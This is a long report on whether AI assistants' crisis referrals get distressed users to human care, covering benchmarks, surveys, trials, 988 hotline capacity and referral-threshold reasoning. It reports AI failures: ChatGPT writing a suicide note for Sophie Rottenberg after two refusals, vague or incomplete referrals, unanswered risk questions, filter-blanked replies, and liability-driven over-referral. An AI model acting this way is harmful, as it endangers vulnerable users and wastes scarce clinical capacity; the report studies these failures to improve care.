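Even a good referral helps Dana only if she acts on it and gets care that works. Researchers have studied in detail what assistants suggest, but only in simulated conversations. The evidence on what people do afterwards comes from small surveys, a few trials and some old search-engine records. Nobody appears to have followed the same people from a chatbot's referral to an appointment.

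### What assistants offer after they notice a crisis

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how 25 models respond to users who disclose a crisis. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the others. For each conversation, a clinician settled on 6 to 20 things that a good final reply should do, such as naming a specific crisis service, and weighted each one. An AI model drafted most of these lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added 1,731 of their own.

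Three AI models then checked whether each reply met each criterion. Their majority answer agreed with individual clinicians (kappa 0.73) slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.64).

The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4%, and the worst, Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick, met 41.2%. Model answers from the clinicians met 98.7%, but the clinicians wrote those with the criteria in front of them, so the figure doesn't show how a clinician would do without preparation. Results differed a great deal by type of criterion:

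| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Respond with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offer usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models rarely wrote anything harmful or preachy, but they were much worse at calming the person down and somewhat worse at pointing them to help. Rein and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the replies they could check met every criterion for recognising the crisis. Of these 36,337 replies, 35.3% (12,824) missed at least one action that the clinician had specified for getting the person help. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

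Of the conversations where the crisis was fully recognised, 35.3% were incomplete, but most of these still directed the person to human help. In a random sample of 200 incomplete conversations, the model encouraged the person to contact some kind of human help in 94.5%, and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77.0%. Only 5.5% offered no human route at all. A total of 8.0%, including that 5.5%, offered no human route suited to the level of risk. This implies that about 2% of all fully recognised conversations offered no human route and about 3% offered no adequate one. These small percentages are rough, since an AI model did the first round of coding and an author independently coded only 20 of the 200.

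Most of the shortfall therefore came from vague suggestions. A model might suggest talking to a professional when the clinician had wanted a particular crisis service or safety step. That could still matter to Dana, who would have to work out late at night which professional to call and whether anyone was open. In 25 of the 120 longer conversations, the model suggested human help early on but left it out of the final reply, the only one scored. A calm user could scroll up to find the earlier suggestion.

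The ranking of the models calls for some caution. Meta, which bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025, made the three highest-scoring models. A different panel of AI judges produced nearly the same ranking, but longer replies tended to score higher. Muse Spark 1.2's replies had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 for the models overall, and it fell from first place to seventh after an adjustment for length. The adjustment may be too harsh, because naming a crisis line or building a safety plan takes words. Still, a person in crisis may not read a 747-word reply, even if it covers everything on a clinician's list. One respondent to a survey in Sentio's *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* (2025) had asked for coping strategies during a depressive episode and wrote that the chatbot "overwhelmed me with information and I didn't want to read any of it".

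Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because a content filter had blocked the text. A user who received an empty reply would get no referral or explanation. This happened in 34.2% of attempts at conversations where the user was growing more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. The overall rate for its successor, Fable 5.1, was 1.7%. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service through which they reached the model, and users of the Claude app may never encounter it.

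It is also uncertain how much a missed criterion matters. Replies that clinicians said they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, only slightly more than the 58.2% met by replies they would not send. The models' preferences raise a similar doubt. The researchers showed each model one of its incomplete replies beside a clinician's reply that met the missing criterion. Usually the model did not pick the clinician's reply as the better message, but could tell that it met the criterion once it was given the criterion's wording. Such cases made up 85% of the weight the models had lost. Companies could probably train models to include the missing steps, but someone first has to establish that the clinicians are right about them.

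### Noticing risk without asking about it

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source safety test for chatbots that people use for mental health support. An AI model plays a user, based on a profile that clinicians designed, and holds a whole conversation with the chatbot. The test then rates whether the chatbot noticed potential risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and kept within the limits of what an AI should do. Clinicians applied the scoring guide fairly consistently.

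In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, the clinicians who checked the test's scoring rated 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These clinicians worked for Spring Health, a company that provides mental health care, and so do the test's makers. Only 1.5% of the clinicians' ratings recorded that the chatbot failed to notice risk, but 53.3% recorded that it failed to find out whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. In 15.2% of ratings, the chatbot named no valid 24-hour crisis service, and in 11.5% it didn't address what might stop the person from using one.

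Not asking probably makes the referral worse too. Dana wrote that her family would be better off without her, which could mean she is thinking of ending her life or she is exhausted and feels like a nuisance. A crisis line tonight suits the first case, and an appointment may suit the second. An assistant that doesn't ask which she means has to guess or list every kind of help.

Bentley and others also ran VERA-MH on ten general-purpose models for a Harvard Business School working paper, *Benchmarking the Safety of General-Purpose Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026). According to a summary by Rein and colleagues, the models were best at detecting risk, and none scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding the user to human care.

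Part of the difference between VERA-MH's top score of 30 and DistressBench's median of 70.3% for usable resources probably comes from the scoring. In the version of VERA-MH that the clinicians checked, one serious omission puts the whole category in the worst class, whereas DistressBench gives credit item by item. A reply that names 988 but never asks what would keep the person from calling could do badly on VERA-MH and fairly well on DistressBench. The clinicians also disagreed about guidance to human care in 34% of comparisons, which was higher than their overall rate.

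In both tests, models were good at recognition but weaker at action. Rein and colleagues regard this shared pattern as the strongest evidence that the problem lies in the models and not in their test. That seems reasonable, since the two tests use different conversations, criteria and judges. But both compare simulated replies with what clinicians think a good reply contains, so neither can show that a reply containing all of those elements gets more people to human help than a short one with a phone number.

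### How many people make contact

An AI company can count how many users press its helpline button, and a helpline can ask callers whether an assistant referred them. Neither kind of figure seems to be public for general-purpose assistants, so the evidence on whether users reach human help is indirect.

The most direct account is *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers at Microsoft and the nonprofit Mental Health America. In May and June 2025, they surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to an AI chatbot, most often ChatGPT, during a mental health crisis. After using the chatbot, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, and 16% went to sleep. None reported contacting a helpline, including people whose chatbot had kept recommending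 one. One respondent wrote that they got frustrated because the chatbot mostly repeated that they should call a helpline, and that they went to bed without calling.

Even in a representative sample, zero out of 53 would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%, which at ChatGPT's scale would still be a lot of calls. This sample wasn't representative. The respondents found the survey through Mental Health America's website and newsletter, nearly four in five were satisfied with what the chatbot had done, and more than half had never tried a helpline. Only four described being actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot. Many of the others were upset after a family row or a breakup, for which a friend may have been a better choice than a crisis counsellor. The survey also predates the one-click contact options that ChatGPT and Gemini now offer.

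Search engines have shown helpline notices for much longer than chatbots have. In *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019) studied ten months of Bing searches from the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan, plus a smaller sample that also covered Google. At the time, Google showed the notices in all four places, but Bing showed them only in the United States and the United Kingdom, so the researchers could compare people who would have seen a notice with people who would not. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they searched about suicide again. Among people who saw a notice, 38.6% of those who clicked on it later made another such search, compared with 40.1% of those who did not click, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

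These results don't show that the notices fail. Cheng and Yom-Tov did not measure calls, and the search records would not show whether someone dialled the number. Later searches are also a poor measure of safety, because a person might stop searching after getting help or after coming to harm. The study does suggest that the notices cause no harm, and the researchers recommended keeping them. Only a larger share of search results discouraging suicide was associated with more searches for prevention information. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent of those results might be the rest of the conversation around the phone number.

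*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) found that OLMo-2-32b, a model whose workings are open to outside researchers, became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of suicide risk. Clinicians recommend the opposite. The researchers warn that people may feel dismissed or abandoned. They tested only this model, which few members of the public use, so the finding may not carry over to ChatGPT or Claude, but it is consistent with the complaint of the respondent who kept hearing about the helpline.

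### Helping people past the obstacle

People who ignore one offer of help sometimes accept another. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* reports a trial in which researchers placed adverts on suicide-related searches, probably beneath the usual hotline banner. Many people clicked the advert, and many then called the national hotline from the page it opened. Evidently some searchers were willing to call but had not done so from the banner, perhaps because they had learned to skip it.

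A better test of what gets people to use crisis resources comes from Koko, the nonprofit whose safety plan Claude now offers. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) randomly assigned users of Koko's mental health app to one of two groups. Software looked for posts that signalled a current crisis. When someone in the treatment group wrote one, the app showed them a brief "barrier reduction intervention" designed to increase use of the crisis resources the app provided. According to a summary of the trial, *Brief Online Help-seeking Barrier Reduction Intervention*, the researchers expected this group to report using crisis resources more often. A later review, *Improving Suicide Prevention in Primary Care*, reports that the intervention increased engagement with crisis services by 23%.

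Participants were randomly assigned to see the intervention, so this is stronger evidence than any survey that the way an app makes a referral affects what people do. But the effect is modest. If 10 in 100 people would have used a crisis service anyway, a 23% increase would raise that to about 12. The result also relies on people's own reports, and the participants had already chosen to join a mental health app, so they may be more open to help than someone who opened ChatGPT to edit an email.

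Ajmani and colleagues came to a similar idea after interviewing 16 clinicians and mental health advocates. They argue that many people in a crisis want help but aren't ready to call a stranger, and that an assistant should first help them get ready. It could ask who in their life might be supportive, help them practise what to say, or explain what a local service does. An assistant might ask Dana what worries her about calling 988 and address that before giving her the number again. The obvious risk is that this delays help for someone in immediate danger. An assistant that misjudges urgency could spend an hour preparing someone who needs to talk to a person now.

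Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that companies such as OpenAI should work more closely with services like 988, and suggested that a trained person might join the chat. This would remove the step at which most people seem to drop out, but some people would probably say less if a stranger might join at any moment. A third of the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed had chosen a chatbot because they feared that humans would judge them, and 26% because they didn't want to burden anyone.

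### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg's case shows that a correct referral can achieve nothing. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave NPR nearly 1,800 pages of her daughter's conversations with ChatGPT. Rottenberg used it mostly for tasks such as recipes and job applications, but she had also given it a popular Reddit prompt that made it act as a therapist called Harry. When she wrote that suicidal thoughts were getting in the way of her healing, ChatGPT praised her courage and produced a six-step plan that included seeing a therapist, considering medication, writing a safety plan and contacting 988.

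That reply would meet many of a benchmark's criteria for resources. It is unclear whether Rottenberg ever contacted 988. She already had a therapist but did not tell her. Reiley thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore, probably because so much of it came as bullet points. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, read the log for NPR and noticed that ChatGPT never explored why Rottenberg didn't want to confide in her therapist or anyone else. Whiteside would have asked about the suicidal thoughts first, including what they had been like that day and what had set them off. The chatbot also refused twice to write a suicide note for Rottenberg, then wrote one when she asked a third time.

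Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to people. Without it, she told NPR, more of the distress would probably have come out in her daughter's relationships with real people, and her daughter might be alive. This is plausible, since telling the chatbot may have relieved some of the pressure that would otherwise have driven Rottenberg to tell a friend. But Reiley also describes a successful young woman who was deeply ashamed of falling apart, and that shame might have kept her from telling anybody. We can't tell from the log which is right, because it doesn't show what she would have done without ChatGPT.

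### Does the assistant replace human care or lead to it?

KFF (2026) polled 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. Of those users, 42% said they later followed up with a mental health professional. Among people who had asked AI about physical health, 58% said they later saw a doctor. The 42% figure comes from 234 people and has a margin of error of eight percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from about a third to a half.

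Some of these people deliberately used AI as a gatekeeper. Seven per cent of all adults, or more than two in five of those who used AI for mental health, had asked it to help them decide whether to seek professional care.

Young adults who ask AI for mental health advice seem no less likely than older users to see someone afterwards, although they come up most often in worries about substitution. Among people aged 18 to 29, 28% had used AI this way and 16% had done so without following up, so about 43% of those users did follow up, almost exactly the rate for users of all ages. The 16% is more than twice the share among people aged 50 and over, but this seems to be because young people are more likely to ask a chatbot.

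Whether 42% is a success or a failure depends on what the same people would have done otherwise. Some of them already had a therapist, and their next regular appointment could count as a follow-up. Some of the other 58% had a bad week and didn't need a clinician. Lack of money can also make AI appear to replace therapy when it doesn't. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to use AI for mental health advice (30% against 14%), and they are also less able to pay a therapist. A survey would find heavy use of AI and little use of therapy among them even if chatbots had no effect on their decisions. The opposite bias is also possible. Someone who has just decided to get help may ask a chatbot and call a clinic in the same week, which would make it look as if the chatbot had led them to the clinic.

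Sentio, which trains therapists and runs a low-fee counselling centre, found that 87% of the people in its survey who used chatbots for mental health support had also had human therapy. Three-quarters rated the chatbot as at least as helpful as a human therapist, which gives them a reason to stop paying for sessions. But people who have had therapy may find it easier to go back. The survey does not establish whether the therapy came before, during or after the chatbot use.

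PBS reported that polls generally suggest AI has not stopped people from seeking professional care, since about eight in ten American adults had asked a health professional for information in the past year and about three in ten had asked AI. Those figures cover all kinds of health, so a person who asked a doctor about a knee and told only ChatGPT about their depression would count among the eight in ten.

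What the assistant replaces also matters. A third of the people surveyed by Ajmani and colleagues had no professional or peer they could reach at the time. One respondent described the chatbot as a bridge through the night until they could phone their regular therapist in the morning. The same comfort every night for six months could keep someone else from ever seeking treatment, and companies may have commercial reasons to let that happen. If researchers asked only whether people used AI and whether they saw a professional, they would count the first person as a success and the second as a failure, without knowing whether the chatbot caused either outcome.

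A randomised trial could separate these explanations. Withholding crisis information from people at risk would be unethical, but a company could give everyone a referral and vary how the assistant makes it, much as Koko did. For people with milder problems, it could compare an assistant that suggests a clinician early with one that first offers several days of self-help. The researchers would need to check, with participants' consent, whether each person contacted a service, got an appointment and felt better some months later. Counting clicks on a helpline button would not be enough, because a person can press the button and hang up, and someone who feels better that night might be less likely to get an appointment the following month.

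## Can crisis lines absorb the people assistants send?

If companies got more Americans to act on a crisis referral, most of the extra contacts would go to 988, the national line launched in July 2022. It answers phone calls in about half a minute on average and could probably take a modest increase. Its text and chat services, its Spanish service and the call centres in some states have much less spare capacity.

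### How a contact reaches a counsellor

988 is a network of more than 200 independent local centres. The federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) oversees it, and a nonprofit, Vibrant Emotional Health, runs it day to day. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how calls, texts and chats reach a counsellor.

If Dana calls, she hears a menu that includes the Veterans Crisis Line and a Spanish-language service. If she chooses the ordinary service, the system uses her phone's approximate location to send the call to a centre in her area. If nobody there answers within about two minutes, the call moves to a national backup centre. Unanswered texts and chats move after about five minutes.

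Until September 2024, the system routed calls by area code, so someone who had moved from Ohio to Texas and kept their number would reach a counsellor in Ohio. It still routes texts this way, and the largest mobile carriers have until April 2027 to start supplying locations for them. For chats, people type in a postcode.

Local counsellors know which clinics and mental health services operate nearby, while staff at the national centres have limited information about them. Some local centres can also send help. Counsellors in North Carolina have been able to dispatch a mobile crisis team since March 2026, according to ABC11's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline marks 4 years* (2026). If Dana's assistant has given her only a phone number, a local counsellor may be the first to name a clinic she could go to.

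### How busy the line is

Between July 2022 and September 2025, 988 received about 19.1 million contacts. Monthly calls grew by 87% over that period, yet the share that a counsellor answered rose from about 83% to about 90%. Texts and chats were more erratic. The average wait for a text was 44 seconds in the best month and more than 12 minutes in the worst, whereas the average for calls never left the range of 31 to 39 seconds. GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026) adds figures for the year to September 2025, which the table combines with those from the earlier report:

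| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts in September 2025 | 460,264 | 119,747 | 92,936 |
| Growth since July 2022 | 87% | 260% | 23% |
| Monthly answer rate, year to September 2025 | 89–90% | 95–99% | 77–95% |
| Average wait by month, same year | about 30 seconds | 1–9 minutes | 1–5 minutes |
| Share answered by a local centre, September 2025 | 83% | 43% | 39% |
| Average conversation, September 2025 | 14 minutes | 53 minutes | 30 minutes |

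The average wait slightly understates how long people wait. It covers only contacts that a counsellor answered, so it leaves out a person who gave up after ten minutes. Timing also starts only after the person has chosen from the menu, according to SAMHSA's *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics*. But not every unanswered call reflects a lack of staff, because some people change their minds or lose the connection.

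Answer rates also vary widely between states, which the national averages don't show. In September 2025, states' own centres answered from about 57% to 100% of their calls. Among the states that handled texts and chats, local answer rates for those contacts ranged from about 6% to 95%. The backup centres pick up many of the contacts that local centres don't answer.

988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report July 2026* (2026) shows that local centres received 499,810 calls that month and answered 86% of them. Another 9% ended before anyone picked up, and the remaining 5% went to the national backup. Rhode Island answered 99% of its calls, in under two seconds on average. Texas answered 68% of its 30,777 calls, while 5,840 ended unanswered and 3,995 went to the backup. A referral to 988 is therefore more reliable in Rhode Island than in Texas.

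Demand is rising quickly, whatever assistants do. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that the line has often received close to or more than 700,000 contacts a month since late 2025, and that the March 2026 total was 15% higher than a year earlier. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) puts growth at 11.5% for the first quarter as a whole. There is room for much more, because fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988, according to Wise (2026), in *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?*

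In June and July 2024, outside advertising campaigns and improvements to the text and chat systems brought in a surge of texts and chats. SAMHSA officials told GAO that the surge contributed to lower answer rates and longer waits in those months. A new one-click button in ChatGPT could have much the same effect as those campaigns, especially if it opens a text or a chat.

### The Spanish and LGBTQ+ services

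The national backup centres work only in English, so when all of the Spanish service's counsellors are busy, people stay in the queue until one is free or they give up. The service answered about 84% of its calls in September 2025, up from about 63% in July 2022, but its answer rate for chats had dropped from about 99% to 76% in just over two years. In the worst month, people who texted waited more than ten minutes on average. Spanish speakers can also use local centres, which can bring in interpreters.

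ChatGPT can recommend 988 as easily in Spanish as in English, but the Spanish service is small, with 11,784 contacts in September 2025. An extra thousand people a month would barely change the national total but would increase the Spanish service's load by more than 8%.

A separate 988 service for LGBTQ+ young people, which callers reached by pressing 3, opened in September 2022. It received 69,571 contacts in June 2025, its last full month, and closed on 17 July. SAMHSA (2025) said that the allocated money had run out and that 988 would focus on serving everyone through the general line. Congress later provided $33.1 million in new funding, and lawmakers of both parties and advocacy groups pressed the health department to spend it, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line restored after 14-month gap* (2026). The option returned at the end of September 2026. KFF's *988's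 LGBTQ Service Rebounds After a Year-Long Trump Administration Shut Down* (2026) reports that its use had quickly rebounded by early December.

An assistant that relies on what it learned in training can miss these changes. In early 2026, it might have told a gay teenager to press 3 when the option no longer existed. A model that learned about the closure might now fail to mention that the service is back. An up-to-date directory avoids both errors if the assistant uses it in its written reply as well as in the banner.

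### Too few counsellors

Matthews, Holliday and colleagues surveyed 988 Lifeline centres between May and July 2025 for *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* (2026), and leaders of 159 of the 206 centres replied. Of the 144 who answered a question about ideal staffing, 71% needed more counsellors than they had. Finding the money to hire was difficult for 89%, including 20% who found it very difficult. Staffing for the contacts they received was difficult for 87%, but only 9% found it very difficult, which suggests that the network is under strain rather than collapsing.

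These are crisis centre leaders' own judgments, and leaders may differ on what full staffing means. Some may also have hoped their answers would help bring in funding. But GAO interviewed officials in 11 states and territories, and those in five also described trouble recruiting or keeping staff. They gave plausible reasons, including stressful work, night shifts and uncompetitive pay.

Centres are typically small. Half had 20 counsellors or fewer, and an average of nine worked on a shift. Most centres also answer other lines, such as local crisis numbers or information services, and 988 accounted for an average of 45% of their contacts. A surge on 988 could therefore lengthen waits on a county's own crisis line, and those longer waits would not appear in the 988 figures.

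Recruiting more volunteers may not be enough to cope with a surge in calls. Matthews and colleagues describe an earlier study in which counsellors who spent more hours a week on calls were more likely to reduce a caller's immediate risk and less likely to send emergency services without the caller's agreement. This held for both paid staff and volunteers. The study can't rule out that better counsellors choose to work longer hours, but it is a reason to doubt that many people doing one short shift a week could replace a few experienced ones.

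Funding for crisis lines is uncertain too. KFF reports that only 12 states have passed a telephone fee to support 988, like the one that pays for 911. Centres in other states rely on funding that can change from year to year. The federal office that coordinates 988 shrank from 24 staff to 18 in the year to September 2025, although it doesn't employ the counsellors.

### How many contacts could assistants add?

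Without referral figures from AI companies, any estimate has to be rough. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and it had earlier estimated that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of possible suicidal intent in a given week. At that rate, 1.8 million people would show such signs each week. If 15% of them are in the United States, which is a guess, that makes 270,000 people a week.

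The example also assumes that everyone who acts on the referral contacts 988 once and would not have done so otherwise. If 5% act on it, 988 gets another 13,500 contacts a week, or about 58,500 a month, equal to 9% of the 672,947 contacts it received in September 2025. If 20% do, it gets about 234,000 more a month, equal to 35% of the September total.

Counsellors' time is a better measure of the burden than the number of contacts, because the average text conversation lasts almost four times as long as the average call. People who are already typing to a chatbot may well prefer to text. Multiplying September 2025's contacts by the average length of each kind of conversation gives about 15.6 million minutes. The extra contacts would add to that total as follows:

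| Share who contact 988 | Extra contacts a month | Increase in contacts | Increase in conversation time if all call | Increase in conversation time if all text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58,500 | 9% | 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 234,000 | 35% | 21% | 80% |

The last column overstates the extra work because some counsellors handle several text conversations at once. Even so, the same 58,500 people could be a minor or a serious increase, depending on whether the assistant's button places a call or starts a text conversation.

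At its latest growth rate of 15% a year, 988 would gain an extra 9% anyway in about seven months, and an extra 35% in more than two years. The 9% increase seems more realistic at present, because none of the chatbot users in Ajmani and colleagues' survey had contacted a helpline. The September 2025 total already includes some of the extra contacts, because ChatGPT was referring people to 988 by then. If the starting point were 700,000 contacts a month, the increases would be 8% and 33%.

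The numbers would be higher if the example also counted users of other companies' assistants, people whose warning signs were not explicit, and people whom an overcautious assistant sends to a crisis line unnecessarily.

### Why waits grow faster than demand

An increase of 9% in contacts can lengthen waits by much more than 9%. Imagine a line with a single counsellor whose calls last 14 minutes on average. Calls arrive at random, their lengths vary, and nobody hangs up. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from dialling to the end of the conversation is

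14 minutes ÷ (1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of time that the counsellor is busy. At 80% the average is 70 minutes. It doubles to 140 minutes at 90%, and doubles again to 280 minutes at 95%. Yet going from 80% to 90% takes only an eighth more calls, and going from 90% to 95% takes about 6% more.

This happens because calls bunch together. When three people ring within ten minutes, a backlog forms, and the counsellor can clear it only in time that would otherwise have been free. A counsellor who is busy 90% of the time has half as much free time as one who is busy 80% of the time, so each backlog takes about twice as long to clear, and more new callers join it in the meantime.

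Real crisis lines do far better than this because their counsellors share a queue. The table applies the same assumptions to larger teams and shows the average wait before someone answers:

| Share of time busy | 1 counsellor | 10 counsellors | 100 counsellors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 second |
| 90% | 126 minutes | 9 minutes | 18 seconds |
| 95% | 266 minutes | 23 minutes | 85 seconds |

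If ten counsellors each had their own line, one caller might wait while another counsellor sat idle. In a shared queue, the first counsellor free takes the next caller. When ten counsellors are all on 14-minute calls, one finishes about every 84 seconds. A large team can therefore be busy most of the time and still answer quickly. But even with 100 counsellors, the wait grows almost fivefold when the share of time they are busy rises from 90% to 95%.

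Callers to a real crisis line also hang up while waiting, which shortens the queue for everyone else. When a service is overloaded, its answer rate may therefore fall while its average wait rises only slightly. In Texas, the average wait in July 2026 was 49 seconds, although 19% of calls ended before anyone answered.

988's local centres are mostly small teams, backed up by a large national pool that shortens waits but has less local knowledge. The Veterans Crisis Line, which the Department of Veterans Affairs runs with about 1,150 responders, answered 99% of its calls in the year to September 2025, after an average of 8.6 seconds. Being one large organisation probably explains some of this performance, but GAO's figures can't separate that effect from the effect of better staffing.

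Sharing also works best when some states are busy while others are quiet. A change to ChatGPT could reach users in every state on the same day, and all the local centres might then overflow into the backup at once. In the backup's worst month, people who texted waited more than 21 minutes on average, including their time in the local queue.

Companies could reduce this risk by warning crisis lines before making changes likely to increase demand. Before 988 began routing calls by location, Vibrant estimated how each state's volume would change and met officials from the states that expected the largest increases. It also has a forecasting tool that helps centres plan shifts. OpenAI or Google could give Vibrant an estimate of the added volume before making a helpline button more prominent, and introduce the change a few states at a time.

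### What 988 does for the people who reach it

The best-known evidence that 988 helps concerns young people. According to PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents' Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026), a recent study found about 4,400 fewer suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 after 988 launched than expected from earlier trends, a difference of 11%. In the states that used 988 most, the difference was 18%. This pattern is consistent with the line saving lives but doesn't prove it, because states where people use 988 heavily may also have better clinics or have expanded other crisis services in the same years.

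The results for the whole population are less striking. Suicide deaths fell modestly in 2024 and were roughly stable in provisional 2025 data. KFF also reports that the share of emergency department visits for suspected suicide attempts was about 7% lower in 2025 than in 2021. Other services expanded over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement came from 988.

National trends also can't show whether a given conversation was good. Shields, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri*, noted that little is known about the quality of care on 988 lines, particularly whether counsellors use proven methods such as safety planning. Answer rates are therefore an incomplete guide for an AI company. If centres handled more contacts by rushing calls, their answer rates would improve while callers got less help.

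Even an excellent call is not treatment, and the clinic a counsellor suggests may be full. GAO warned in an earlier review of crisis services that delays in care are common and may make a crisis more likely.

The services between crisis lines and clinics are growing but short of staff. In 2024, 34 states had mobile crisis teams available statewide, and 25 had crisis stabilisation services, where people can get short-term care. Mobile teams handled 40% more cases than in 2022. In *Acting as the Face of a Broken System*, mobile crisis workers complained of having too few experienced colleagues, and one described getting two hours' sleep between a night on call and the next day's shift. Extra federal funding that helped some communities expand these teams expires in 2027.

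KFF also expects changes to federal health programmes to leave more people without insurance. Some of them will lose access to regular care and turn to 988, so a shortage of treatment could lengthen the crisis line's queue even if assistants sent nobody there.

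## How readily should an assistant refer when clinicians are scarce?

If a clinic is full, an appointment that goes to one user can't go to the next person on the list. An assistant that referred every unhappy user to a psychiatrist would miss very few people who needed one, but those people would wait longer because of everyone else it had referred. How readily it should refer a user depends on how likely that user is to need the care and on what the next person would lose.

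### A rule for the threshold

Let *p* be the chance that a person has an acute need, *B* the benefit of care if the need is real, and *V* the value of the same slot to the next person waiting. Assume for now that someone without the need gains nothing from the slot. Referring the person then produces an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and costs the next person *V*, so it does more good than harm when

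*p* × *B* > *V*, which is the same as *p* > *V* ÷ *B*.

The referral threshold is therefore *V* ÷ *B*. If *B* is 100 and the next person would gain 20 from the slot, the threshold is 20%, so the assistant should refer only people whose chance of acute need is higher than that. If the next person would gain 5, the threshold is 5%. If Dana's chance is 10% in both cases, her expected gain is 10, so she should get the slot in the second case but not in the first.

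When a service has spare capacity, *V* is close to zero and even a small chance of need justifies a referral. A well-staffed crisis line at a quiet hour is roughly in this position. *V* is much higher for a psychiatric bed, which one patient may occupy for weeks while other very ill people wait.

Yamin and colleagues derive a threshold differently, from the losses caused by the two possible errors. They divide the loss from an unnecessary referral by the sum of that loss and the loss from a missed emergency. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad, the threshold is one in eleven, or about 9%. The two rules are equivalent. An unnecessary referral wastes *V*, while a missed emergency loses *B* but leaves the slot for someone else, a net loss of *B* − *V*. The two losses add up to *B*, so the threshold is again *V* ÷ *B*. A company that tells its model to treat a missed emergency as ten times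 as bad as an unnecessary referral has in effect set *V* at about 9% of *B* for every clinic.

### What if the assistant doesn't know *V*?

An assistant usually can't see who is waiting at a clinic, so the best it can do is use an average for *V*. Suppose *V* is equally likely to be 5 or 20. The average is 12.5, which gives a threshold of 12.5%. Dana, at 10%, never gets a referral, even when she would gain 10 and the next person would lose only 5. Someone with a 15% chance always gets one, even when he would gain 15 and the next person would lose 20. Live information about waiting times would only partly reduce these errors, because a long queue may consist mostly of mild cases.

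The assistant's estimate of *p* may be wrong too. Most of the models Yamin and colleagues tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so a stated 10% did not mean 10 emergencies in 100 such cases. The researchers suggest that a hospital's clinicians choose how to weigh the two errors, review a modest sample of local cases, and pick the cut-off that works best on those cases. This seems practical for a hospital, but it is harder for ChatGPT because its users would need a different cut-off in each county and perhaps at each hour of the day.

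A model with no instructions about *V* still behaves as if it had a threshold. Yamin and colleagues inferred these default thresholds from the answers of six models, each at three levels of reasoning. The defaults ranged from a moderate to a strong emphasis on avoiding missed emergencies, and they shifted when the same model reasoned for longer. When the instructions specified a weighting, GPT-5.4 followed it closely, the two Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough, and GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely moved when they answered without reasoning.

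Researchers can at least state their assumptions about capacity when they test a model. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, has separate scoring rules for different health systems. Where hospitals have plenty of room, a model loses 50 points for treating an emergency locally. Where hospitals are nearly full, the penalty for missing an emergency is smaller, and a model loses 8 points for referring someone who could have stayed at the local clinic. The best model may therefore differ between the two systems.

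### What if the company is blamed only for missed emergencies?

Newspapers report on people who died after a chatbot didn't refer them to help. They are unlikely to report on a man who waited an extra week because a chatbot had sent several people with exam nerves to his clinic, since neither he nor the clinic would know the reason. Suppose a missed emergency does the company 999 points of harm through lawsuits and bad publicity, and an unnecessary referral does it 1 point of harm by annoying users. The best threshold for the company is then 1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1%. The calculation leaves out *V*, so the company would refer people as readily to a full clinic as to an empty one.

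This wouldn't require any bad intentions. Staff who care about users would also notice the deaths and not the longer waits.

### A worked example with 10,000 users

The chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested recognised 94.4% of psychiatric emergencies, but they also rated 47.6% of urgent cases as emergencies. To see what those rates would mean where emergencies are rarer than in the test, suppose that 10,000 people describe their distress to an assistant, and 1% of them have an emergency:

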